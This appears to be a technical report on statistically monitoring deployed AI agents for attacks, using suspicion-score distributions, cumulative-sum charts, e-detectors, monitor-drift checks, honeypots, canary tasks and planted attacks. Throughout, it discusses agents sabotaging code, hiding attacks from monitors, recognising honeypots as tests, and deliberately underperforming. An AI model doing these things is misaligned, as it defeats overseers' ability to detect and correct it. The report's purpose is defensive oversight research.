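A real sample needs a somewhat larger gap, because the theory describes the limit of infinitely large samples. Still, the table shows that collecting more data helps little against good concealment. If attacks scored only one standard deviation above ordinary work, the company would need about 4 billion trajectories to reach the boundary.

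The gap can also vary between attacks. Cai and Wu show that in this model, the largest gaps then determine whether detection is possible. A company is therefore most likely to learn that attacks are happening from the clumsiest ones.

When attacks score only slightly higher than ordinary work, the most informative threshold is twice as far above the ordinary average as the average attack score. Few attacks score that high, but ordinary work does so even more rarely. In a simulation in the 2014 review, 1,000 of a million scores came from a distribution two standard deviations higher than the rest, and higher criticism clearly separated this case from pure noise. The mean would have risen by only twice its chance variation, while the number of scores more than three standard deviations above average would have risen by 4.3 times its chance variation. But the unusual scores in that simulation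 were 100 times as common as attacks in the example here.

Monitors that score in whole numbers from 1 to 10 can't provide such a high threshold. If one ordinary trajectory in 200 scores 10, even the highest threshold gives a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

A more serious weakness is that higher criticism assumes the baseline distribution of ordinary scores is known, and small errors in its far tail can look like attacks. Donoho and Jin applied the test to gene measurements from leukaemia patients and got a p-value (the probability of a result at least that strong by chance) of about 0.00005 when they assumed the scores followed a bell curve. When they built the baseline by shuffling the data instead, the p-value was about 0.01.

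*Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) addresses the case where the ordinary distribution is unknown. *Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (2015) describes one test for that case, but it requires the distribution to be symmetric, and suspicion scores tend to bunch at the low end. The 2015 paper also cites simulations in which other tests had much more power than higher criticism at a given sample size. A company would have to try several tests on its own records before relying on one.

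### Three patterns and their likely causes

The shape of a change in the distribution can help explain its cause. These invented counts show how 100,000 trajectories might score before and after three kinds of change.

| | 0–19 | 20–39 | 40–59 | 60–79 | 80–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80,000 | 15,000 | 4,000 | 900 | 100 |
| All scores tend to rise | 66,000 | 23,000 | 8,500 | 2,200 | 300 |
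| The top thickens | 79,900 | 15,000 | 4,000 | 900 | 200 |
| The middle fills and the top thins | 78,000 | 15,000 | 6,300 | 660 | 40 |

When all scores tend to rise, the most likely causes are a new kind of work or a change in the monitor. The columns for scores below 80 show that routine work now scores higher too. A company that counted only scores of 80 or more would miss this, see three times as many flags, and might suspect a sudden rise in attacks.

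Small edits to a monitor's instructions can shift its scores. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the retailer Target in which an AI judge rates product recommendations from 1 to 10. A change in the response format and scoring instructions cut the share of recommendations with alerts from 24.1% to 20.3% on nearly the same set. Scoring old and new trajectories with the same version of a monitor rules out such edits as the cause of a shift.

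New kinds of work are harder to rule out, because the monitor may be less reliable on them. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for separating harmless changes in a classifier's inputs from those that make it less accurate. The method draws many slightly different versions of the classifier and checks whether they disagree more than usual. A company could try this on its monitor, although the experiments used images and medical data, not records of agents' work.

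Another approach is to subtract any overall shift in the scores and look at what remains. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this to check whether a company that sells access to one AI model is secretly answering some requests with a cheaper one. Honest companies use different settings, which make all responses look more or less unusual. The test adjusts for this shift and then counts the responses that still look unusual, because a substitute model adds such responses. Without the adjustment, the test lost all its power to detect substitution in three of the four settings tested. The same adjustment to suspicion scores would remove the effect of a stricter monitor, but it would also hide a real rise in misbehaviour that affected most of an agent's work.

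A rise in the number of trajectories with very high scores, with no other change in the distribution, is the best sign of more blatant misbehaviour. In the table, the number of trajectories that score 80 or more doubles, while the mean rises by less than a tenth of a point. About half of these trajectories are new cases, so reviewers can check what caused the increase. The new cases may still turn out to be harmless, for example if one team has begun security testing.

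It helps to know which kinds of work produce the extra high scores. At Target, Nesen and colleagues found a calculation error because low ratings clustered in a few product categories. The overall totals could easily have hidden it. Examining each kind of work separately also makes rare attacks easier to detect. If all the attacks in the earlier example occurred in 1% of the traffic, they would make up one in 1,000 trajectories in that traffic. With a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.001, the company would need about 10,000 trajectories of that kind, or a million in total, instead of 77 million. But it would have to know which kind of work contained the attacks, or else test many kinds and accept more false alarms.

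### Whether better concealment would show

If more scores fall in the middle of the range and fewer at the top, the model may have become better at concealment, so that attacks which used to score 90 now score 50. This would be the most useful pattern for tracking attack capability, because the flag rate would fall as the danger grew. But other causes can produce the same pattern.

Fewer glaring mistakes would mean fewer high suspicion scores, and harder tasks would produce more ambiguous work with mid-range scores. The change may reflect a real gain in effective capability, but it may also come from a new instruction to ask before deleting anything.

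The monitoring software can also create the pattern. Storf and colleagues recorded a score of 5 whenever the monitor gave no valid score, for instance when it refused to answer. Under this rule, if a monitor began refusing to rate the most alarming trajectories, their scores would drop from 9 or 10 to 5 even though the agents had not changed. Recording missing scores separately avoids this problem.

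The size of the drop also helps test whether concealment caused it. In the table, the number of trajectories that score 80 or more falls from 100 to 40. If concealment explained the whole drop, at least 60 of the original 100 would have been attacks, and a reviewer who read ten of those 100 would have found about six. A company whose reviewers had read many of these trajectories and confirmed no attacks could therefore reject concealment as the main cause, unless the reviewers had failed to recognise attacks they read.

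If attacks are rare, better concealment would change the distribution of scores far too little to notice. With one attack per 100,000 trajectories and a recall of 0.9, it would remove 0.9 trajectories from the 100 or so with the highest scores. The company would need about 77 million trajectories to detect that drop. To rule out that the attacks had stopped, it would also have to detect the same 0.9 trajectories among the 4,000 with middling scores, which would take about 3 billion trajectories. Reading a sample wouldn't help much either, since 50 of those 4,000 trajectories would have about a 1% chance of including an attack.

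OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't fit the pattern. Astra is the more capable attacker, but flags for both severe and milder misbehaviour fell. A company that waited for suspicion scores in the middle of the range to become more common would have missed this gain in capability.

If a larger share of suspicion scores falls in the middle of the range and a smaller share at the top, that is a reason to measure recall again, provided that the monitor, the kind of work and the handling of missing scores have stayed the same. The change alone is not enough to show that the model's attack capability has risen.

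### Broad changes show up in hundreds of prompts

Tests can detect some changes in a model's behaviour with very little data. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the same prompts to an original model and a possibly changed one, and scores every response from 0 to 1 for some behaviour. A small neural network then bets on how the two sets of scores differ, learning from earlier batches. It starts with one unit of imaginary money, and the test reports a change when the total reaches 20. If the models behave the same, no betting strategy can be expected to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%.

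The researchers removed the safety training from three small open models and tested whether the toxicity of their responses had changed. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of even the smallest changes within 2,000 prompts, and larger changes took fewer prompts to detect. When nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

A change in all scores is much easier to detect than a change in a few, because every trajectory provides evidence. If all scores rise by a fifth of a standard deviation, the change can be detected in the mean after about 160 trajectories. If only one trajectory in 100 changes by that amount, detecting it takes about 1.6 million, since making a change 100 times rarer multiplies the number needed by 10,000. Counting scores above a high threshold reduces the number needed, but the sample still has to contain some attacks. If one trajectory in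 100,000 is an attack, even a perfect monitor needs 300,000 trajectories for a 95% chance of seeing one, by the rule of three.

Mei and colleagues measured how quickly detection weakens as a substitute model writes fewer of the responses. With 200 short responses, their test had a 73% chance of detecting an older version of the same model when that version wrote a quarter of them, 33% when it wrote a tenth, and 9% when it wrote a twentieth. In another setting, with longer responses, the chance was at most 7%, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of them. A change that affects many responses can also go undetected if it barely affects their scores.

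Even large changes can escape notice if nobody runs the right test. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. There is also little evidence on how well monitoring works in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini et al., 2026) reviewed 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, and only nine included an evaluation in live use.

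Richter and colleagues also used their test to compare models on a capability, the quality of translations from English into Spanish and French. The test distinguished Llama 3 from a better translation model in nearly every run after 100 samples. But they had set it to ignore any difference no larger than the one they got by adding worked examples to Llama 3's prompt. A company that wanted to track elicitation gains of this kind after deployment would have to set a lower tolerance and score the skills that matter for attacks. Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden behaviour that ordinary prompts never trigger.

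## Flag rates over time: telling a real change from noise

A company that monitors its agents gets a new flag count every week and has to decide each time whether the count reflects a real change. Factories face a similar problem with product quality, and in the 1920s Walter Shewhart introduced charts for detecting when it falls. Statisticians have since adapted these methods to disease outbreaks and computer security. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for applying them to deployed language models, whose behaviour can shift when the users, the tools or the model itself change.

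### The cost of checking every week

Suppose flags average 50 a week, and the company runs an ordinary significance test on each week's count, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. That risk may be tolerable for a single test, but over 52 weeks in which nothing changes, the company should expect two or three false alarms and has a 93% chance of at least one.

Two quantities describe a method of repeated checking better than a significance level does. The first is the average time between false alarms, which statisticians call the average run length. For the weekly test at 5%, it is 20 weeks. The second is the detection delay, the average time from a real change to the alarm. A higher threshold lengthens both, so a company has to decide how many false alarms it will accept in exchange for faster detection. Even if false alarms average ten years apart, the chance of having one in any given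 year is almost 10%.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, calculated how repeated checking reduces the sensitivity of a monitor that tracks a language model's accuracy over its last 20 answers. If accuracy starts at 80%, a single check at the 5% level can reliably detect a drop of about 24 percentage points. If the same 5% risk of a false alarm is spread across 67 checks, the smallest detectable drop rises to 38 points. Pooling the answers from 18 conversations lowers it to 9 points.

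### The cumulative-sum chart

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed a chart that adds up evidence from week to week, so that several moderately high counts can raise an alarm even if none of them is remarkable. To detect a rise from 50 to 75 flags a week, it works like this:

1. Subtract 61.7 from the week's count.
2. Add the result to the running total.
3. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
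4. Raise an alarm if the total reaches 15.4.

The reference value of 61.7 is the weekly count at which the evidence favours neither the old rate nor the new one. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* gives the standard formula, (λ₁ − λ₀)/ln(λ₁/λ₀), where λ₀ is the old weekly average and λ₁ is the new one. The formula assumes that counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events, in which the variance equals the mean. Resetting the total to zero prevents low counts in spring from building up a large negative total that would hide a rise in summer.

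The threshold depends on how long we want the average wait before a false alarm to be. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) shows that a threshold of b, in units of log-likelihood, gives an average wait of at least eᵇ weeks. For a wait of ten years, or 520 weeks, b is ln 520, or 6.25. Dividing by ln(75/50) converts this to 15.4 flags.

In this invented series, the underlying rate rises at the start of week 5.

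| Week | Flags | Flags minus 61.7 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | −9.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 63 | +1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 48 | −13.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 57 | −4.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 70 | +8.3 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 66 | +4.3 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 71 | +9.3 | 21.9 (alarm) |

The total was last at zero in week 4, so the rise most likely began in week 5. The company can then check which tools or instructions its operators changed around that time.

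A Shewhart chart, which is simpler, would raise an alarm whenever a single week reached 72 flags. It would have about the same false-alarm interval but would not yet have detected this rise. On average, the two charts detect a jump to 75 flags a week about equally fast. For a rise to only 60, the Shewhart chart takes about 14 weeks, while a cumulative-sum chart designed for that rise takes about 7.

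A chart designed for a rise to 75 detects a rise to 60 poorly, because 60 is below its reference value and the total tends to fall back to zero. The company can run three charts at once, designed for rises to 60, 75 and 100. Keeping the overall rate at one false alarm in ten years would require setting each chart to one in 30 years, which lengthens the detection delay by only about 18%.

The reference value also has to scale with the amount of monitored work. If the monitor reads 20% more trajectories than usual in one week, the reference value for that week should be 74.

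Public health agencies and researchers use such charts. *Mobile Phone–based Infectious Disease Surveillance System, Sri Lanka* describes one that tracked how many reports vets submitted each week. The researchers chose settings that would give one false alarm every 52 weeks.

### How long a real rise takes to show

The statistician Gary Lorden found a simple approximation for the shortest possible delay. It depends on the information per week, I, which measures how strongly an average week after the change favours the new rate over the old one. For Poisson counts,

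I = λ₁ ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

If T is the average number of weeks between false alarms, the delay is about ln(T)/I. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that an alarm needs ln(T) units of evidence, and that each week after the change supplies I units on average. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reports that Lorden proved in 1971 that no method can do substantially better in the worst case when T is large, and that Page's chart reaches this limit. The proof assumes that the company knows both rates.

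| Change in weekly count | Information per week | Delay with one false alarm in ten years | Delay with one false alarm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 75 | 5.4 | 1.2 weeks | 0.7 weeks |
| 50 to 55 | 0.24 | 26 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 1 to 2 | 0.39 | 16 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.039 | 160 weeks | 100 weeks |

The approximation is rough for very short delays, partly because a weekly chart can't raise an alarm in the middle of a week. With the threshold of 15.4, a jump from 50 to 75 takes a little under two weeks to detect on average.

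Accepting ten times as many false alarms shortens the delay by only about 37%, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the interval. More detections help much more. Whatever the starting rate, a doubling takes about as long to detect as it would have taken to collect 16 detections at the old rate. (A single planned comparison needs about nine, but it accepts a much higher risk of a false alarm.)

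A company that confirms about five attacks a year (the last row of the table) would need about three years to notice that attacks had doubled. By then it would probably have replaced the model several times. OpenAI, for example, went from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra between March and September 2026.

Counting every flag gives larger numbers but doesn't necessarily detect a rise sooner. In the earlier example of a month with 108 flags, doubling the attacks adds only 8 flags, and a monthly chart with one false alarm in ten years would take about 17 months to detect that rise.

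### Uneven weeks, slow rises and full queues

Real counts usually vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. One badly configured job can produce 30 flags in an afternoon, and a product launch can change everyone's work for two weeks. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (2024) points out that the standard limits for count charts don't account for overdispersion.

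Variation beyond chance can greatly increase false alarms. If weekly counts average 50 and vary only by chance, their standard deviation is about 7, and a week with 72 or more flags occurs about once in ten years. If the standard deviation is 14, such a week occurs about every four months. The company can raise the threshold to avoid the extra false alarms, but a rise then takes about four times as long to detect, because each week's count provides only about a quarter as much information.

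A short baseline may not reveal that counts don't follow a Poisson distribution. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) works through a series of 200 particle counts, using the first 50 to set up charts on the deliberately wrong assumption that the counts were Poisson. One common type of chart raised its first alarm at the 31st of the remaining counts, and the researchers concluded that the Poisson assumption didn't fit the data. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks*, a study of Ross River virus, tested a cumulative-sum chart based on the negative binomial distribution, which allows for more variation than the Poisson does.

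The baseline average is also uncertain. A four-week average is typically off by 3 or 4 flags even if counts vary only by chance. If the true rate is 54 and the company believes it is 50, a week with 72 or more flags occurs about once every 90 weeks instead of the expected once in ten years.

The baseline period also has to come before the change. In Şenol's experiments, accuracy in long conversations fell from about 60% to about 10% within 20 turns, before the detectors had recorded any normal performance. A company that starts its chart the same week it deploys a new agent could have a similar problem.

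Gradual rises are harder to detect than sudden ones. If the rate climbs by one flag a week from 50, it takes 12 weeks to pass 61.7, and until then the running total tends to fall. A moving baseline makes gradual rises even harder to detect. If the company compares each week with the average of the previous eight, and the rate keeps climbing by one flag a week, each week is on average only 4.5 flags above its baseline, even after the rate has doubled. That is less than the chance variation. Dozens of small edits that improve elicitation after deployment could produce this kind of rise. The company can guard against missing such a rise by keeping a second chart with a fixed baseline.

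If reviewers read a fixed number of flags each week, the number of attacks they confirm can stay flat while attacks rise. Suppose the monitor raises 1,000 flags a week, 10 of them attacks, and reviewers read a random 50. On average, they confirm one attack every two weeks. If attacks and harmless flags both double, that rate stays the same. If only the attacks double, a chart of confirmed attacks takes about 33 weeks to raise an alarm. It would take less than two weeks if reviewers read every flag.

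Acting on flags also changes later counts. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in hospitals. When an algorithm predicts that a patient is at high risk, doctors are more likely to give preventive treatment, which changes the outcome the algorithm was meant to predict. Feng and colleagues warn that ignoring this can increase false alarms, and that too much trust in the algorithm may delay detection of a decline in its performance. Similarly, if reviewers respond to flags by restricting an agent's access, its later counts no longer show what it would have done with the old access.

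### Tests that stay valid at every check

A company can't easily confirm a chart's false-alarm interval through testing. Şenol notes that a detector that raises no alarms on 12 unchanging streams of data could still have as much as a 22% chance of a false alarm on each stream. Newer methods offer a mathematical guarantee that depends on fewer assumptions.

One way to test for a change in flag rates is to use an e-process, a running measure of evidence that works like the fortune of a gambler who bets that something has changed. Richter and colleagues used such a test to compare language models. If nothing has changed, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the fortune ever reaches the alarm level. A company can therefore check the evidence every day, or every minute, without raising the risk of a false alarm above that limit.

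An ordinary e-process tests whether the data have differed from the baseline since the start. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) adapts the idea to a change that begins at an unknown time. In one version of the method, a new gambler joins every week with one unit, and the company watches the gamblers' combined fortune. If nothing has changed, the expected fortune after n weeks is at most the n units they brought. If the company raises an alarm at 520 units, the average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least 520 weeks.

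To update the combined fortune each week, the company adds one unit for the new gambler and multiplies the total by that week's betting return. If the return is the likelihood ratio for 75 flags against 50, the combined fortune in the seven-week series is about 0.15 units after week 4, 34 after week 5, 203 after week 6 and 9,000 after week 7. It passes 520 in week 7, the same week the cumulative-sum chart raises its alarm.

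That bet still relies on the Poisson distribution. Other bets need only an upper limit on the average and known bounds on each observation, as with a flag rate, which must lie between 0 and 1. Shin and colleagues applied one to the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the average before any change was −1 or lower. They set the false-alarm interval to at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons. The method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

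*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes e-detectors as the first methods with a provable limit on how often false alarms occur for many problems of this kind. The observations don't have to be independent, and the guarantee doesn't depend on when the change comes. But it holds only while each week's expected flag rate, given all earlier data, stays within the baseline limit. If harmless work becomes more unusual for two months and raises the flag rate, the e-detector may raise an alarm, and that alarm won't be a statistical error.

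A company could instead limit the chance of ever having a false alarm. Shin and colleagues show that a change then typically takes longer to detect the later it occurs, because the same small chance of a false alarm has to cover an unlimited monitoring period. For monitoring that runs for years, limiting how often false alarms occur is more practical.

E-processes can also work within a single trajectory. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses them to stop tasks that are likely to fail, based on the scores that automatic checkers give an agent after each step. Across six datasets and three agents, it controlled false alarms better and caught more failures than the alternatives tested. The method learns from a few hundred trajectories with known outcomes, and a company that wanted to detect attacks this way would rarely have enough real attacks to learn from.

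### When the monitor changes

Monitor drift is a change in how a monitor scores the same work, for example after the company replaces the monitor or edits its instructions. If the monitor runs on another company's model, the provider may update that model without notice. Flags could then rise from 50 to 75 a week, and a cumulative-sum chart would soon raise an alarm, even though the watched model hadn't changed.

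A company can check for monitor drift by keeping a fixed set of old trajectories and rescoring them with the current monitor. Suppose the old monitor flagged 100 of 10,000 stored trajectories and the new one flags 150. If the company used to see about 50 flags a week, it should now expect about 75 from its usual work. If it sees 90, the new monitor probably doesn't explain all of the rise. The company can then restart its chart with a baseline of 75, although this adjustment is only approximate if current work differs from the stored work.

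A random sample of old trajectories will show changes in the false-positive rate but probably not in recall, because 10,000 ordinary trajectories may contain no attacks. The company therefore also needs a set of known attacks. If the old monitor flagged 160 of 200 known attacks and the new one flags 180, recall on those attacks has risen from 0.8 to 0.9.

### An experiment in separating the two kinds of drift

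*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this approach on AI judges that score the quality of a language model's work. When scores fall, either the work has become worse or the judge has become stricter. To tell these apart, Li kept a set of 200 items with human ratings. After every five new pieces of work, the current judge rescored one item chosen at random from this set. An e-process tracked the gap between the judge's score and the human rating. Since the items and their ratings stayed the same, only a change in the judge could shift the average gap.

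A second e-process tracked the quality of new work. If both e-processes raised alarms, the method attributed them to the judge unless the quality alarm came first by more than a set number of items. Li ran the method on one dataset of assistant answers and one of summaries. Each stream had 1,200 items, any change came at item 300, and each condition had 60 runs.

In one experiment, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. The method identified a change of judge in all 60 runs on assistant answers and 50 of 60 on summaries, and never attributed the change in scores to the work being judged. The test was easy in one respect, because the quality alarm responded only to falling scores, so the new judge's higher scores couldn't trigger it.

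Li also gave the original judge stricter instructions, which could trigger the quality alarm. In half of these runs, the work had also become worse, but the method was still supposed to identify the judge as the cause, because an altered judge makes the quality alarm unreliable. With the longest waiting period, 300 items, it identified the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and the work in the other 10. On summaries, where the stricter instructions lowered scores more, it identified the judge in all 120 runs. With a waiting period of 50 items, it wrongly identified the work as the cause in 29 runs on assistant answers and 5 on summaries.

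Li compared the e-process with the common procedure of repeating a 5% significance test on a moving window after every new observation. On unchanging streams, the repeated test raised a false alarm 75% of the time for assistant answers and 67% for summaries, while the e-process did so 3% of the time for both. Li also tried a method closely related to the cumulative-sum chart, with a threshold based on 60 separate unchanging streams. It raised false alarms 8% of the time for assistant answers and 3% for summaries, but it detected the switch to the more generous judge in only 8% of runs on assistant answers and 40% on summaries.

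The fixed set has to be large enough, and the judge has to rescore it often enough. With only 50 items and one rescored after every 20 positions, the method detected the more generous judge in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li made the judge harsher, the method with this smaller set wrongly attributed the change to the work in 48 of 60 runs on assistant answers, because the quality alarm came too long before the alarm for a change in the judge.

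A company that controls its own monitor can rescore the whole set of fixed items before switching versions, so frequent rescoring matters more when somebody else can change the monitor without notice. Li's method is also weaker when the judge changes on only one topic, because it pools all the items. For example, a change in how the judge scores security work could be hard to see in a set that is mostly ordinary coding.

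### New kinds of attack

A fixed set isolates changes in the monitor because the watched model can't affect the set. For the same reason, the set can't show that the watched model has found new ways to attack.

Suppose agents make 10 attacks a month, all of a familiar kind, and the monitor has a recall of 0.9, so it flags 9 of them. After operators add a new tool, the agents still make 10 attacks a month, but 8 are of a new kind that the monitor catches only a quarter of the time. It now flags about 4 in total. When the company rescores its fixed set of old attacks, recall is still 0.9. The company might wrongly conclude that the monitor is as good as ever and that attacks have fallen by more than half, and the unchanged recall would make it more confident in that conclusion.

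The records can also become outdated. If a newer model reveals less in its chain of thought, as GPT-6 Astra does, a monitor could keep its high recall on old trajectories but become much less useful on new ones. If developers repeatedly tune the monitor on the same fixed set, its recall on that set may also rise much more than its recall on other attacks.

Li recommends refreshing the fixed items from time to time. Replacing all of them at once would break the series, because a drop in recall could come from harder examples or a worse monitor. To link the old and new sets, the company can score both with the same version of the monitor when it switches. If the monitor flags 90% of the old attacks and 60% of the new ones, the gap is due to the examples, and the company can track recall on each set separately from then on. But the new set will still contain only attacks that somebody has already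 caught or imagined.

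## Honeypots, canary tasks and planted attacks

Honeypots, canary tasks and planted attacks are all active signals. Honeypots test whether the model would act, canary tasks test whether it can, and planted attacks test whether the overseers would notice an attack.

Suppose a company worries that an agent might sabotage its code. The company could set up a honeypot by giving the agent a task it can't finish honestly and an easy way to switch off the check it keeps failing. For a canary task, the company could ask the agent once a day to find a subtle weakness in an isolated copy of a program. For a planted attack, it could slip a record of an agent hiding such a weakness into the monitor's queue.

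| Result | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes more honeypots | It is more willing to act in such situations, or better at spotting them | Whether it could carry out a real attack |
| The model takes fewer honeypots, or none | It is less willing to act, or better at recognising tests | Which of the two |
| Canary success rises | Effective capability has risen on that skill | Whether the model would use the skill to attack, and whether it has only learned this task |
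| Canary success stays level | There is no large gain on that skill | Gains on other skills, or deliberate underperformance |
| Overseers catch fewer planted attacks | Monitoring or review has become worse at catching attacks of that kind | Whether any real attacks are happening |
| Overseers catch as many planted attacks as before | Monitoring still works against those attacks | Whether it works against a more capable attacker |

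Results from the three tests are easier to interpret together. Suppose a company gives its model a browser. The model then completes more canary tasks but still ignores every honeypot, and the monitor catches as many planted attacks as before. The model can now do more, and the honeypots have given no sign that it would misuse its new abilities. But if none of the planted attacks used a browser, the company doesn't know whether its monitor would catch one that did, so it should write some browser-based attacks next.

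### How many trials each test needs

If a monitor catches 57 of 60 planted attacks, the best estimate of its recall on such attacks is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 99%. The share of similar attacks it misses could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to 14%, which is more than a tenfold range.

Detecting a change takes more trials. Suppose a model succeeds at 5% of canary tasks and the company wants to know if this rises to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about 110 tasks before the change and 110 after. At three tasks a day, each batch takes about five weeks. If a long record has already established the old rate, about 50 tasks after the change are enough. The same arithmetic applies to planted attacks, so detecting a fall in recall from 95% to 85% also takes about 110 attacks in each period.

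When a model takes none of n honeypots, which is the usual result, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on how often it would take one at about 3/n. For 300 honeypots, the limit is about 1%. This assumes that every honeypot was a real test. If the model recognised 270 of them and ignored them for that reason, only 30 were informative, and the limit rises to about 10%.

### Where to set canary tasks, and why they wear out

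A canary task is useful only if the success rate has room to rise. The table shows how the same gain in ability would affect tasks of different difficulty, if it multiplied the odds of success on each by about 3.4. (Real gains are less uniform.)

| Success rate before | Success rate after | Tasks needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.7% | 1,000 |
| 5% | 15% | 110 |
| 50% | 77% | 40 |
| 95% | 98.5% | 330 |

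Tasks that the model solves half the time detect this gain soonest, but there are good reasons to choose mostly canary tasks that the model now usually fails. A rise from 5% gives early warning of a skill that the model mostly lacked, whereas a rise from 50% mainly shows that it has become more reliable at something it could already do. Harder tasks also stay useful for longer. After two more gains of the same size, the success rate on a task that began at 50% would be 97%, leaving almost no room to measure further gains, while the rate on a task that began at 5% would be 66%. Tasks that the model never solves may be too hard to register any gain for a long time, so a sensible set would include several levels of difficulty.

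Even a well-chosen task can stop being a useful test of a skill before the model has acquired that skill. An agent with a memory may keep notes on the solution, the task may end up in training data, or engineers may adjust the agent software until it handles the task well. In each case the success rate rises, but the gain may not extend to other tasks. The company can check by holding back variants of each task, with different files and a different weakness to find. If success rises on the familiar version but not on the variants, the model has probably learned that particular task rather than the general skill.

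Canary tasks have to be harmless, so they test skills that an attack would need, such as finding weaknesses or keeping track of a long plan, rather than a whole attack.

### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have long used a form of planted attack. Software adds the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag and records whether the security screener reports it. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who catch too few of these images to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

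Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied one European airport where screeners caught 88% of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images of bags. When 51 screeners reviewed 600 of these images, they judged about a third unrealistic. Some objects lay at an impossible angle or seemed to pass through something else in the bag. Others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

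The researchers concluded that the 88% hit rate on fake threats probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, for example, their hit rate on the rest would be about 82%. But screeners who do well on the fake threats also tend to do well in a separate certification test, so the scores are still useful for comparisons. A company could likewise learn from a fall in the share of planted attacks it catches, even if that share overestimates its recall on real attacks.

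Screeners found fault with 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside luggage. For AI monitoring, this suggests building planted attacks into long, cluttered records of real work, although nobody has shown that the finding carries over.

### People miss what they rarely see

Planted attacks also test the people at the end of the process, who tend to miss rare targets. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners miss rare targets too.

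The effect may be even larger for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the earlier example, real attacks made up about 0.09% of the reviewers' queue (9 of about 10,000 flags).

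The closest parallel to a planted attack is a hospital study. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. The scans carried invented names, and radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file a final abnormal report. They missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 scans in one sitting, knowing that it was a study, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers. Cancer was rarer in the clinic, but the two settings also differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a company that measured its reviewers' recall only in a dedicated test session could overestimate it.

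In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined results from 29 publications and found that people became much more reluctant to report targets when they were rare, but did not clearly get worse at telling them from other things. Most of the studies used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, so they give little direct evidence about targets as rare as attacks. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that lapses of attention are the main reason people miss rare targets. An AI monitor that reads each trajectory separately presumably avoids both problems, since it has no memory of the harmless ones it has already read.

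### Planting attacks changes what reviewers find

Reviewers may get better at finding attacks if they see more of them. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners in the 2013 study improved while checking a set of bags with many threats, and that the improvement lasted into the next set, where threats were rare again.

Planted attacks may only help reviewers find similar attacks. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a T or an O among similar letters and scattered extra trials with known targets through the task. When all the extra targets were Ts, the students got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a further experiment suggested that this was because the students looked first at shapes that resembled the more common extra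 target but didn't search more of the display. If reviewing attack records is like searching for letters, planting only familiar attacks would train reviewers to find familiar attacks but not new ones.

Other methods may work as well as planting attacks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people check each scan.

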